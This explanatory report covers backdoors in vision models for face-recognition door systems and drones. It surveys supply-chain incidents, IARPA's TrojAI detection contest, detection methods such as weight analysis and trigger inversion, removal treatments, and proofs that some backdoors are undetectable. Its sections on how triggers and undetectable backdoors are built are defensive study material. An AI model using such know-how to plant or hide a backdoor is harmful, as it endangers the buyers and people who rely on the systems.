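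These files attack the computer that loads the model, though the model itself may still give good answers. They show that developers download files from strangers and that attackers take advantage of this. An attacker who gained control of a developer's computer might then be able to alter a model or its data.

In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded a tampered language model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted one. They did this to warn people, so it shows that criminals could do the same but is not evidence that any have.

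Attackers have also exploited the software that developers build on. In late 2022, someone published a malicious package with the same name as a package required by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Some developers' computers installed the fake package, which sent user names and private files to the attacker. Gao and colleagues had warned that attackers could plant backdoors this way, but the PyTorch attacker only stole information.

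Attackers can also get in through hosting platforms. Companies increasingly rent services that train, store and run their models alongside those of other customers. The security company Wiz found flaws in SAP's service that let its researchers reach customers' private files, and it found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues say that such flaws could allow an intruder to change models. Wiz reported the SAP flaws to the company so that it could fix them, and the cases do not show that a criminal had used the flaws before Wiz found them.

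An insider doesn't need to exploit any of these flaws. The case most like a backdoor happened at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, where an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by changing code without permission. Reese and colleagues rely on a Reuters story that cited Chinese media, and admit that little is known about the case. According to the public account, the intern disrupted training but did not hide a behavior in the model for later use. Still, someone who can change training code unnoticed has the kind of access that the most successful attacks in this field require.

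The other insider cases concern theft. Tesla accused former engineers of taking code for its driver-assistance system, and US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI secrets. Copying a file doesn't change the product, so these cases show only that insiders can reach valuable models and are sometimes willing to break the rules.

As a last step before putting a model on a drone, developers often compress it by storing its weights less precisely, because a small computer such as a Jetson has limited memory and power. Smith and Ingram cite academic attacks on object detectors in which the full-size model behaves normally and compressing it activates the malicious behavior. They give no example outside research, but the possibility is a reason for buyers to test the version that will run on the device.

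### No known case in the wild

None of these incidents involved a model with a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They based this on public reports and their program's tests, which applied its detection methods to models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

How much a clean scan proves depends on the number of models and the quality of the scanner. Suppose that a share $p$ of the models in a repository have a backdoor, and the scanner recognizes a share $s$ of backdoored models. A scan of $n$ randomly chosen models then finds nothing with probability

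$$(1 - sp)^n$$

Suppose a scanner that recognizes 60% of backdoors checks 1,000 models and finds none. If one model in 200 had a backdoor, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the result would be good evidence that backdoors are rarer than that. If one in 2,000 had a backdoor, it would happen 74% of the time. The clean result therefore wouldn't rule out 500 backdoored models in a repository of a million.

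The calculation also assumes that the scanner recognizes every kind of backdoor equally well, including those designed to evade it. It covers only models that somebody could download and scan, so it leaves out a detector that a dishonest contractor trained for one army and would not put in a public repository.

The first real attack might not be recognized as one. A door opening for a stranger or a drone misidentifying a truck would look like an ordinary recognition error. If the drone crashed or exploded, investigators might have no model left to examine.

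Still, the absence of known cases is some evidence that these backdoors are rare. Criminals and spies have had access to AI repositories, libraries and companies for years, and in the cases that have come to light they stole data, ran malicious code or disrupted the work. Those attacks get results immediately, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the right customer installs the model and the attacker later gets a trigger in front of its camera. Most attackers probably don't think this is worth the effort. A government preparing for a war might, and it would have good reasons to keep a successful backdoor secret.

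### When the supplier is the suspect

Most of the incidents above involve someone interfering with an honest supplier's work, but a customer may also distrust the supplier itself. In September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026).

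According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, which the government had made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

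The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Even if a company has the technical ability to change its product in ways that endanger a customer, a government's motive for singling it out can still be what the company said.

Backdoor research supports the government's premise about the technology. Nearly all of the most reliable attacks on detectors, robots and face-verification systems assumed that the attacker controlled training, as a model's maker does. A maker that supplies updates keeps this control after the sale, so a customer who has tested one version knows little about the next.

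The premise is true of every company that trains a model, so it is a reason to be careful with all of them but cannot by itself show that one is more dangerous than another. To judge that, a customer needs evidence about the supplier's intentions, obligations or security. Anthropic's stated limits on military use are evidence of a kind, but people interpret them in opposite ways. They could be a sign that the company might interfere with a mission it disapproved of, though one could also argue that a supplier planning to do so secretly would have no reason to announce its objections in advance.

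Kearns's complaint about the Royal Navy's cameras has a similar structure. Kearns says Chinese law obliges every Chinese company to help the country's intelligence services and keep that help secret. On this view, a Chinese part is a risk whether or not its maker has done anything wrong. The argument is more specific than the one about Anthropic because it identifies a duty to a foreign government as well as an ability to cause harm, but it would also apply to many harmless parts.

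A supplier keeps more influence over some models than others, depending on how it delivers them. A detector on a drone is usually a file that the customer holds. Without a connection, the maker cannot change it once the drone is in the air, so any harmful behavior would have to be in the file already. If the model runs on the maker's own servers instead, the maker can change it at any time. Frequent updates make the difference smaller, because the customer has to trust each new file as much as the first. Ukrainian developers, for example, repeatedly retrain their target-recognition models as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

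### What buyers can ask for

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. It recommends that organizations record where their data came from, check that it has not changed, and sign approved versions. It also suggests asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they contain no data known to be compromised.

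Checking for changes relies on a hash, a short number that a standard formula $H$ calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel or weight gives a completely different number. The supplier publishes the hash of the original file, and the customer accepts a download only if

$$H(\text{file received}) = H(\text{file published})$$

An attacker who can replace the file might also replace the published hash, so the supplier can add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the file was safe when it was approved, so a model that already had a backdoor, whether from poisoned data or a dishonest employee, would still have a valid signature.

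The table matches the main measures to the entry points. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures, safe loading and isolated testing for models, while Reese and colleagues suggest the limits on insiders.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of where data came from | Data from unknown or abandoned sources | Poison from a source the buyer trusts |
| Hash for each training file | Files swapped after a domain changes hands | Files poisoned before anyone calculated the hash |
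| Signed model file | Lookalike uploads and changes on a hosting platform | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Safe loading and isolated testing | Malicious code in a model file | A backdoor in the weights |
| Limited access and constant checks on staff | Unauthorized changes by insiders or intruders | Misuse by someone whose job is to change the model |
| Supplier's certificate | Data already known to be bad | Poison nobody has discovered |

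Checking training data against hashes can flag harmless pictures. A website may resize a picture or save it in another format for innocent reasons, and the hash will no longer match. A developer who discards every such picture loses good data, but making exceptions can let in pictures that an attacker has altered.

As a defense against insiders, Reese and colleagues point to Apple's system for running AI models on its servers. It gives employees only the access their work requires and regularly replaces the computing environment with a fresh one, which would erase an unauthorized change. Replacement works for a model in use, provided the fresh copy is clean. A team still developing a model has to keep its changes, so it needs people or programs to review them.

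A buyer can also reduce the number of outsiders involved. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, designed a system that retrains recognition models only on trusted pictures from the user's own aircraft. This would keep poisoned public datasets out of retraining, but it would not remove a backdoor already in the starting model and would do little about a dishonest member of the unit that collects the pictures.

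A consultant writing for TechRadar warns that checking every component in every system would make new technology painfully slow and expensive to develop, especially for small companies that would have to redesign and recertify a product to replace one part. A long investigation of each $50 guidance module would cost too much for a drone that will fly once, but the maker could investigate the AI model once and sign it, since every module runs the same file. An office with a single face terminal will mostly depend on what the manufacturer is willing to disclose.

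Records of origin are useful even when they don't prevent poisoning. If somebody discovers years later that a public dataset or a popular detector was compromised, a company with good records can find out which of its products used it and replace their models. Without those records, the company would have to inspect every model for a backdoor, which is much harder than searching a log.

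## The TrojAI program and whether a buyer can find a backdoor

A signature or a record of origin can't show whether a model already had a backdoor when its supplier approved it, so the buyer has to examine the model itself. TrojAI, which IARPA ran from 2020, was the largest public test of whether that works. IARPA wanted software that engineers could use to check a model quickly before deploying it. Research teams competed to build detectors, while NIST and other test organizations prepared the models to be checked.

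The test organizations trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Their tasks included classifying images, detecting objects, controlling simulated robots, processing text and recognizing malware. The program left out backdoors in a model's structure, which Reese and colleagues consider easier to find.

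### How a round worked

Each round covered one kind of task. The organizers published some models and revealed which had backdoors, so that the teams could develop detectors. NIST kept other models secret on its own servers, so the teams couldn't examine them by hand. Each team submitted its detector as a program, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection. NIST then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The organizers held back a further set of models to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the secret ones through repeated submissions.

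For each model, the detector gave a probability $p$ that it had a backdoor. At first, the organizers mainly scored detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty that is low when the detector is confident and right:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the model has a backdoor} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.999 gets 6.9, although a buyer would reject the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, which did not help them find backdoors.

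The organizers later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. AUC is the chance that the detector assigns a higher probability of being backdoored to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Later rounds also became more realistic. The organizers published fewer example models, and sometimes only one with a backdoor and one without.

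### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical signs of tampering without running the model. It usually involves four steps:

1. The developer of the detector collects many models and records which ones have backdoors.
2. A program summarizes each model's weights, for example by their average, their spread and their largest values in each layer.
3. An ordinary classifier learns which summaries are typical of backdoored models.
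4. The buyer's software calculates the same summaries for a new model, and the classifier gives a probability.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes one of the simplest traces. The last layer of many image classifiers multiplies a list of features $h_j$, none of them negative, by a separate row of weights for each label $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, h_j$$

The label with the highest score $s_k$ wins. If a trigger is supposed to turn any picture into "speed limit", that label has to win with many different combinations of features. Training tends to achieve this by raising the weights in its row, so the row's average stands out. The detector can measure how far with a standard test for outliers:

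$$Q = \frac{\text{largest average} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest average} - \text{smallest}}$$

Suppose four labels have averages of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.2. Then $Q$ is 0.83, which is suspicious. If the last average were 1.3, $Q$ would be only 0.33.

This test suits backdoors that work on every kind of picture. It would not help with most commercial face-recognition systems, because their models produce face embeddings and so have no row of weights for each employee.

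*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses the weights themselves instead of summaries. Its method picks the weights that best separate known clean models from known backdoored ones and gives each a positive or negative importance. The units inside a network have no fixed order, so weight number 500 may have different functions in two models trained from scratch. The method therefore sorts the weights by size to make the models comparable. For one group of traffic-sign classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44, worse than guessing, to 0.90.

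If a developer adapted the suspect model from a public one, the detector can subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes. In one object-detection round, this raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96. Many drone developers start from public models, so they could use this method. But if the public model already contained the backdoor, the subtraction would remove much of the evidence.

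Weight analysis is usually fast, and one team's detector checked a whole set of simulated robot controllers in about ten minutes. It tends to detect backdoors less well as models grow, because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes that look like ordinary variation, while a small network needs bigger changes. Larger models also have more weights, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which differences matter. Reese and colleagues warn that the designs being compared also differed in other ways, so size may not explain the whole decline.

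### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the suspect model and searches for a pattern that sets off a hidden behavior. For an image classifier, the search works roughly like this:

1. The detector takes some clean pictures and picks a label that an attacker might have chosen.
2. It adds a pattern to the pictures and measures how strongly the model now favors that label.
3. It calculates which small changes to the pattern would make the model favor the label more, makes those changes and repeats the process many times.
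4. It starts again with another label.
5. It reports a backdoor if it finds a small pattern that works on most of the pictures.

In mathematical terms, the detector looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which marks the pixels that the pattern covers, that minimize

$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\; t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first part is small when the model $f$ gives the suspected label $t$ to the altered pictures. The second part penalizes large patterns, because a big enough picture of a stop sign would make any model output "stop sign", and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

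Each search has to run the model thousands of times, and the label the attacker chose is unknown. A model with 100 labels needs 100 searches if the trigger works on every kind of picture. If the trigger works only on one kind, such as stop signs, the detector may have to try every pair of original and target labels, which makes 9,900 searches. A team led by Purdue University ran every search briefly and then concentrated on those where the pattern was shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older methods.

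Object detectors are even harder to check for backdoors, because each picture can contain many boxes and a trigger might affect any of them. In the August 2022 round, a scanning tool had ten minutes per model, but several existing methods would have needed about 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few minutes by dropping unpromising boxes early.

ODSCAN also searched only for patches with straight edges. That made sense in a contest where the triggers were polygons, but a buyer wouldn't know the trigger's shape. Trigger inversion generally assumes a small trigger that always looks much the same, and an object seen from different angles doesn't fit that assumption well. This may partly explain why Neural Cleanse, an early version of the method, missed most of Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses backdoors.

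### Scores on the tasks closest to doors and drones

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in the later rounds.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Learned control, fixed grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
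| Learned control, random grid, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the four image-classification rounds before these, the best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93.

A backdoor detection method's score can depend heavily on the models used to test it. In the August 2022 object-detection round, the models came in two designs and were trained on one collection of pictures, and the linear method scored 0.96. In the February 2023 round, the models were more varied and its score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. A buyer of camera or drone software is more likely to face the second situation, since suppliers use many designs and seldom share their training pictures.

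The perfect scores for learned control come from simple grids with lava, like the one that Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used. The trigger, a cross of five lava squares in the random grid, made the simulated robot move into the lava. The research institute SRI found these backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. Its detector measured how much each part of the scene influenced the policy's choices and its estimate of how well things were going. Nearby lava counted strongly against moving forward in an ordinary policy, but not in a backdoored one. The detector worked almost as well in the random grid without adjustment.

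This might not work as well on a drone, where it is less obvious what a healthy policy should avoid. The organizers also built a more realistic test in which a wheeled robot drove toward a target in a simulated 3D space. Other objects wandered through the space, and if they took certain positions relative to the robot, such as following behind it, the robot drove at an obstacle. Because the trigger is a pattern of movement, there is no patch for a detector to reconstruct.

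The organizers added all the image triggers digitally, so the scores also don't show whether the detectors would find a backdoor triggered by a real T-shirt or a sticker on a car roof.

### From a contest score to a purchase

Half of the models in the contest had backdoors, but the share among models on sale is probably far smaller, so more of a buyer's alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which is possible with an AUC of about 0.96. In the contest, nine out of ten of its alarms would be correct. If a buyer checks 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, the detector flags nine of those ten and also 999 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

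An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of sabotage. Trigger inversion has an advantage because it gives the buyer a pattern to test. Weight analysis gives only a probability, and the supplier could reasonably ask what is supposed to be wrong with the model. The buyer could run weight analysis on every model, since it takes little compute, and then run trigger inversion on the flagged ones, but would miss any backdoor that weight analysis overlooked.

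Detectors also tended to work best on the round they had been built for. NIST ran each detector from three early image-classification rounds on the models from the other two rounds. Several that had done well in their own round did badly in the others, though one team's detectors became more general over time. In one round, the same team's early submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones, which suggests that the detectors had partly memorized the published models.

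Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. For the December 2020 image-classification round, NIST combined 17 detectors and got a cross-entropy penalty of 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best single-team combination. Five well-chosen detectors did practically as well as all 17. The gain probably arises because detectors built in different ways make different mistakes.

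However, many detectors made some of the same mistakes. In most of the first ten rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models had often received stronger training against adversarial examples than other clean models. If that pattern holds outside the contest, a supplier who trains a model to resist adversarial examples may also make it more likely to be wrongly flagged.

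### Weaknesses that nobody planted

One possible cause of such false alarms is what Reese and colleagues call a "natural trojan", a weakness that works like a backdoor although nobody planted it. It can arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from data that nobody has tampered with. In their example, a model that identifies buildings from the air has learned that sports fields usually belong to schools. It might then mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school, and an army that knew about the weakness could build a soccer field on its base on purpose.

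The test team looked for similar weaknesses in a real classifier of satellite images. The classifier had learned about 60 kinds of site from a collection of over a million images, and it was right 67% of the time. For each kind of site, the team compared the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ in two groups of images, for example those taken during one particular hour and all the rest:

$$z = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

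Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images in the groups, and $e$ is the error rate for both groups combined. In a single comparison, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. For military facilities, the value for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock was −14.3. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but chance is very unlikely to produce a value so far from zero. The hour may not be the cause, because images taken at that time could also come from different places than the other images. Even so, an opponent could use the pattern to work out when the classifier is least reliable.

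It is hard to tell such a weakness from sabotage by looking at the model. In the hypothetical case from IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a backdoored model labels anyone with a military patch a civilian. An inspector might discover this behavior and still not know whether an attacker had planted it or the training pictures had happened to show many civilians in military surplus jackets. The mistake is equally dangerous to a soldier who relies on the drone, whatever its cause. The cause matters more to a buyer deciding whether to sue the supplier, or a government deciding whether another country has attacked it.

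One experiment in the final report showed a fairly clear difference between natural trojans and planted ones, although the report's summary says that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and a sabotaged one. The test team designed patches to fool the traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, and set aside any that turned out to be rediscovered triggers. The remaining small patches on the sign worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones, but none succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. The team concluded that natural and planted trojans are effectively different kinds of weakness.

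That helps only if the inspector has the exact trigger. Trigger inversion usually produces an imperfect copy, and Purdue's team found that copies of real triggers in object detectors often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. Patches designed to fool clean detectors could also succeed more than half the time. A pattern that works in 60% of pictures could therefore be an imperfect copy of a planted trigger or a patch that exploits a natural weakness.

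Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural patterns from planted backdoors by checking which of the model's internal features a pattern changes. Suppose a pattern makes the model mistake a truck for a bus. Ex-Ray first finds the features that normally distinguish trucks from buses. If the pattern changes mostly the same features, it is probably just imitating a bus, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If it changes other features, a planted backdoor is more likely. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. Ex-Ray still relies on an assumption about what backdoors look like, which Khaddaj and colleagues argued is unavoidable.

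### Checking face recognition

None of TrojAI's rounds used face recognition, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would work on door cameras. Trigger inversion is also harder to apply there, because a face-embedding model has no list of labels for the detector to try and the trigger may be an ordinary object that people wear.

The earliest public attempts to find a backdoor involved models that recognize a fixed list of people. In a contest sponsored by the US Army around 2020, teams searched for a trigger hidden in face-recognition data. A group from Duke University scanned every identity for an unusually strong response, then located the part of the picture that caused it.

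Raj, Pal and Arora's method, described earlier, is meant to identify the object itself, and its five best guesses include the right one about three quarters of the time. Five is few enough that a building's operator could test them all by having a stranger try on each object in front of the camera.

*From Detection to Correction* proposes a defense called TrueBiometric, which checks pictures instead of the model. Several large models that process both images and text vote on whether a face picture contains a trigger, and the system adds noise to suspicious pictures to cancel the trigger's effect. This could work well for a sticker or a patterned mask, but ordinary glasses seem harder because most pictures of people wearing them are harmless.

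Alexander Unnervik's doctoral thesis at the Swiss research institute Idiap deals with embedding models. It compares the suspect model with another face-recognition model that somebody else trained. The two models describe the same face with different numbers, so the method first learns a conversion $T$ from one set of numbers to the other, using ordinary faces. For a new picture $x$, it then calculates

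$$\cos\big(T f(x),\; g(x)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two models. The value is high when both models see the same person. If a trigger makes one model see somebody else, the value drops.

Le Roux and colleagues had suggested a similar check but thought it would need at least one model known to be clean. Unnervik's results suggest that it can also work when both models have backdoors. This makes sense if the backdoors differ, because a trigger for one model would not mislead the other in the same way. But two models that inherited the same backdoor from a poisoned dataset might agree on the wrong person.

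The comparison can raise an alarm only when a picture contains the trigger. It would therefore be more useful on a working door, where it could stop the intruder, than in a test before purchase.

### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who suspects a model may not want to throw it away, especially if it was expensive to train. From 2022, TrojAI also studied removal. The organizers scored it by how much of the attack it stopped and how much ordinary accuracy it kept:

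$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 98% to 95%, the fidelity is $0.90 \times 0.97$, or about 0.87. For a model that never had a backdoor, fidelity depends only on accuracy.

The table compares three treatments that SRI tested on image classifiers in 2024.

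| Treatment | Attack still succeeds | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the model's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The text of the final report gives 0.94 for the last method instead of 0.97.) Removing weights did the most harm to models without backdoors, leaving them right only about half the time. A buyer who treated every model this way as a precaution would repeatedly lose accuracy, mostly in models that had no backdoor to remove.

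The most successful method does not change the model's weights. An extra network compares the model's internal activity for each new picture with its activity for 300 reference pictures, and corrects the activity when it looks abnormal. The backdoor is still in the model, so a copy of the model without the extra network is unprotected. SRI trained this network on 288 classifiers that did a similar job, half of them with backdoors. In matching tests, the attack succeeded 18% of the time with suitable reference pictures and 29% of the time with pictures from a different source. A company protecting one unusual drone model might have neither the classifiers nor suitable pictures.

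Rejecting suspicious images causes fewer problems in a building access system than in a military drone. An employee whose picture is rejected can use a badge, but a drone that ignores every suspicious frame might miss the vehicle it is looking for.

Another team developed a method called selective amnesia, which does change the weights. It retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until the model loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its normal task. It then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small number of correctly labeled pictures. The person using the method doesn't need to know the trigger.

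Another team blurred the pictures before classifying them, because many triggers consist of sharp details. Blurring may hide a small pattern, but large sunglasses would still be visible.

For language models, the best fidelity on the public leaderboard was only 0.52. This low score could also matter for robots that use vision-language-action models. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. A treatment that stops the triggers used in a test may leave others working, and the buyer cannot be certain that none remain.

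### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Research published in 2026 found that current scanners miss some backdoors. Better scanners may catch those, but mathematicians have shown that, under certain assumptions, no practical scanner can catch every backdoor.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. They proved that the company can give any classifier a backdoor that the customer can't detect by testing it. More exactly, let $D$ be any test that chooses inputs, sees the answers and then decides whether the model is suspicious. If $f$ is the honest model and $\tilde f$ the backdoored one, then

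$$\big|\Pr[D \text{ flags } \tilde f\,] - \Pr[D \text{ flags } f\,]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is so small that the test is practically useless. The proof assumes that standard cryptography is secure and that the customer has only a realistic amount of computing power.

This part of the theorem covers customers who can only query the model, as with a service that runs on the supplier's computers. A customer who holds the file can also inspect the weights, as most of TrojAI's detectors did. The researchers proved a stronger result for such customers, showing that even someone with the weights and the training data can't find the backdoor. But this result applies only to certain simple networks that keep most of their weights random, and it also assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks in cameras and drones.

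TrojAI's test models did not use this kind of backdoor, so the theorem is consistent with the program's high scores. But it limits what a clean scan can prove about a supplier with the skill and motive to build such a backdoor. An attacker who only slips pictures into someone else's training data lacks the control the theorem requires.

Goldwasser and other colleagues later asked whether a customer could remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), they proved that this is possible for some tasks with a known mathematical structure. The simplest case is a task whose correct answers follow a linear function $h$, for which

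$$h(x) = h(x + r) - h(r)$$

for any $r$. Instead of giving the model a suspicious input $x$, the customer picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts the answers. Both questions look random, so they are unlikely to contain the trigger, even if $x$ does. The customer gets the right answer without learning whether the model had a backdoor, provided that the model is right on nearly all random inputs.

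Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser's work with showing that removing backdoors might avoid some of the difficulties of detecting them, and TrojAI moved further toward removal in its last year. But the proof in Goldwasser's work depends on a rule that connects the correct answer for one input with the correct answers for others, and nobody knows such a rule for faces or for vehicles seen from the air. Adding random numbers to an employee's photograph turns it into noise, and the model's answer to that noise doesn't help identify the person at the door.
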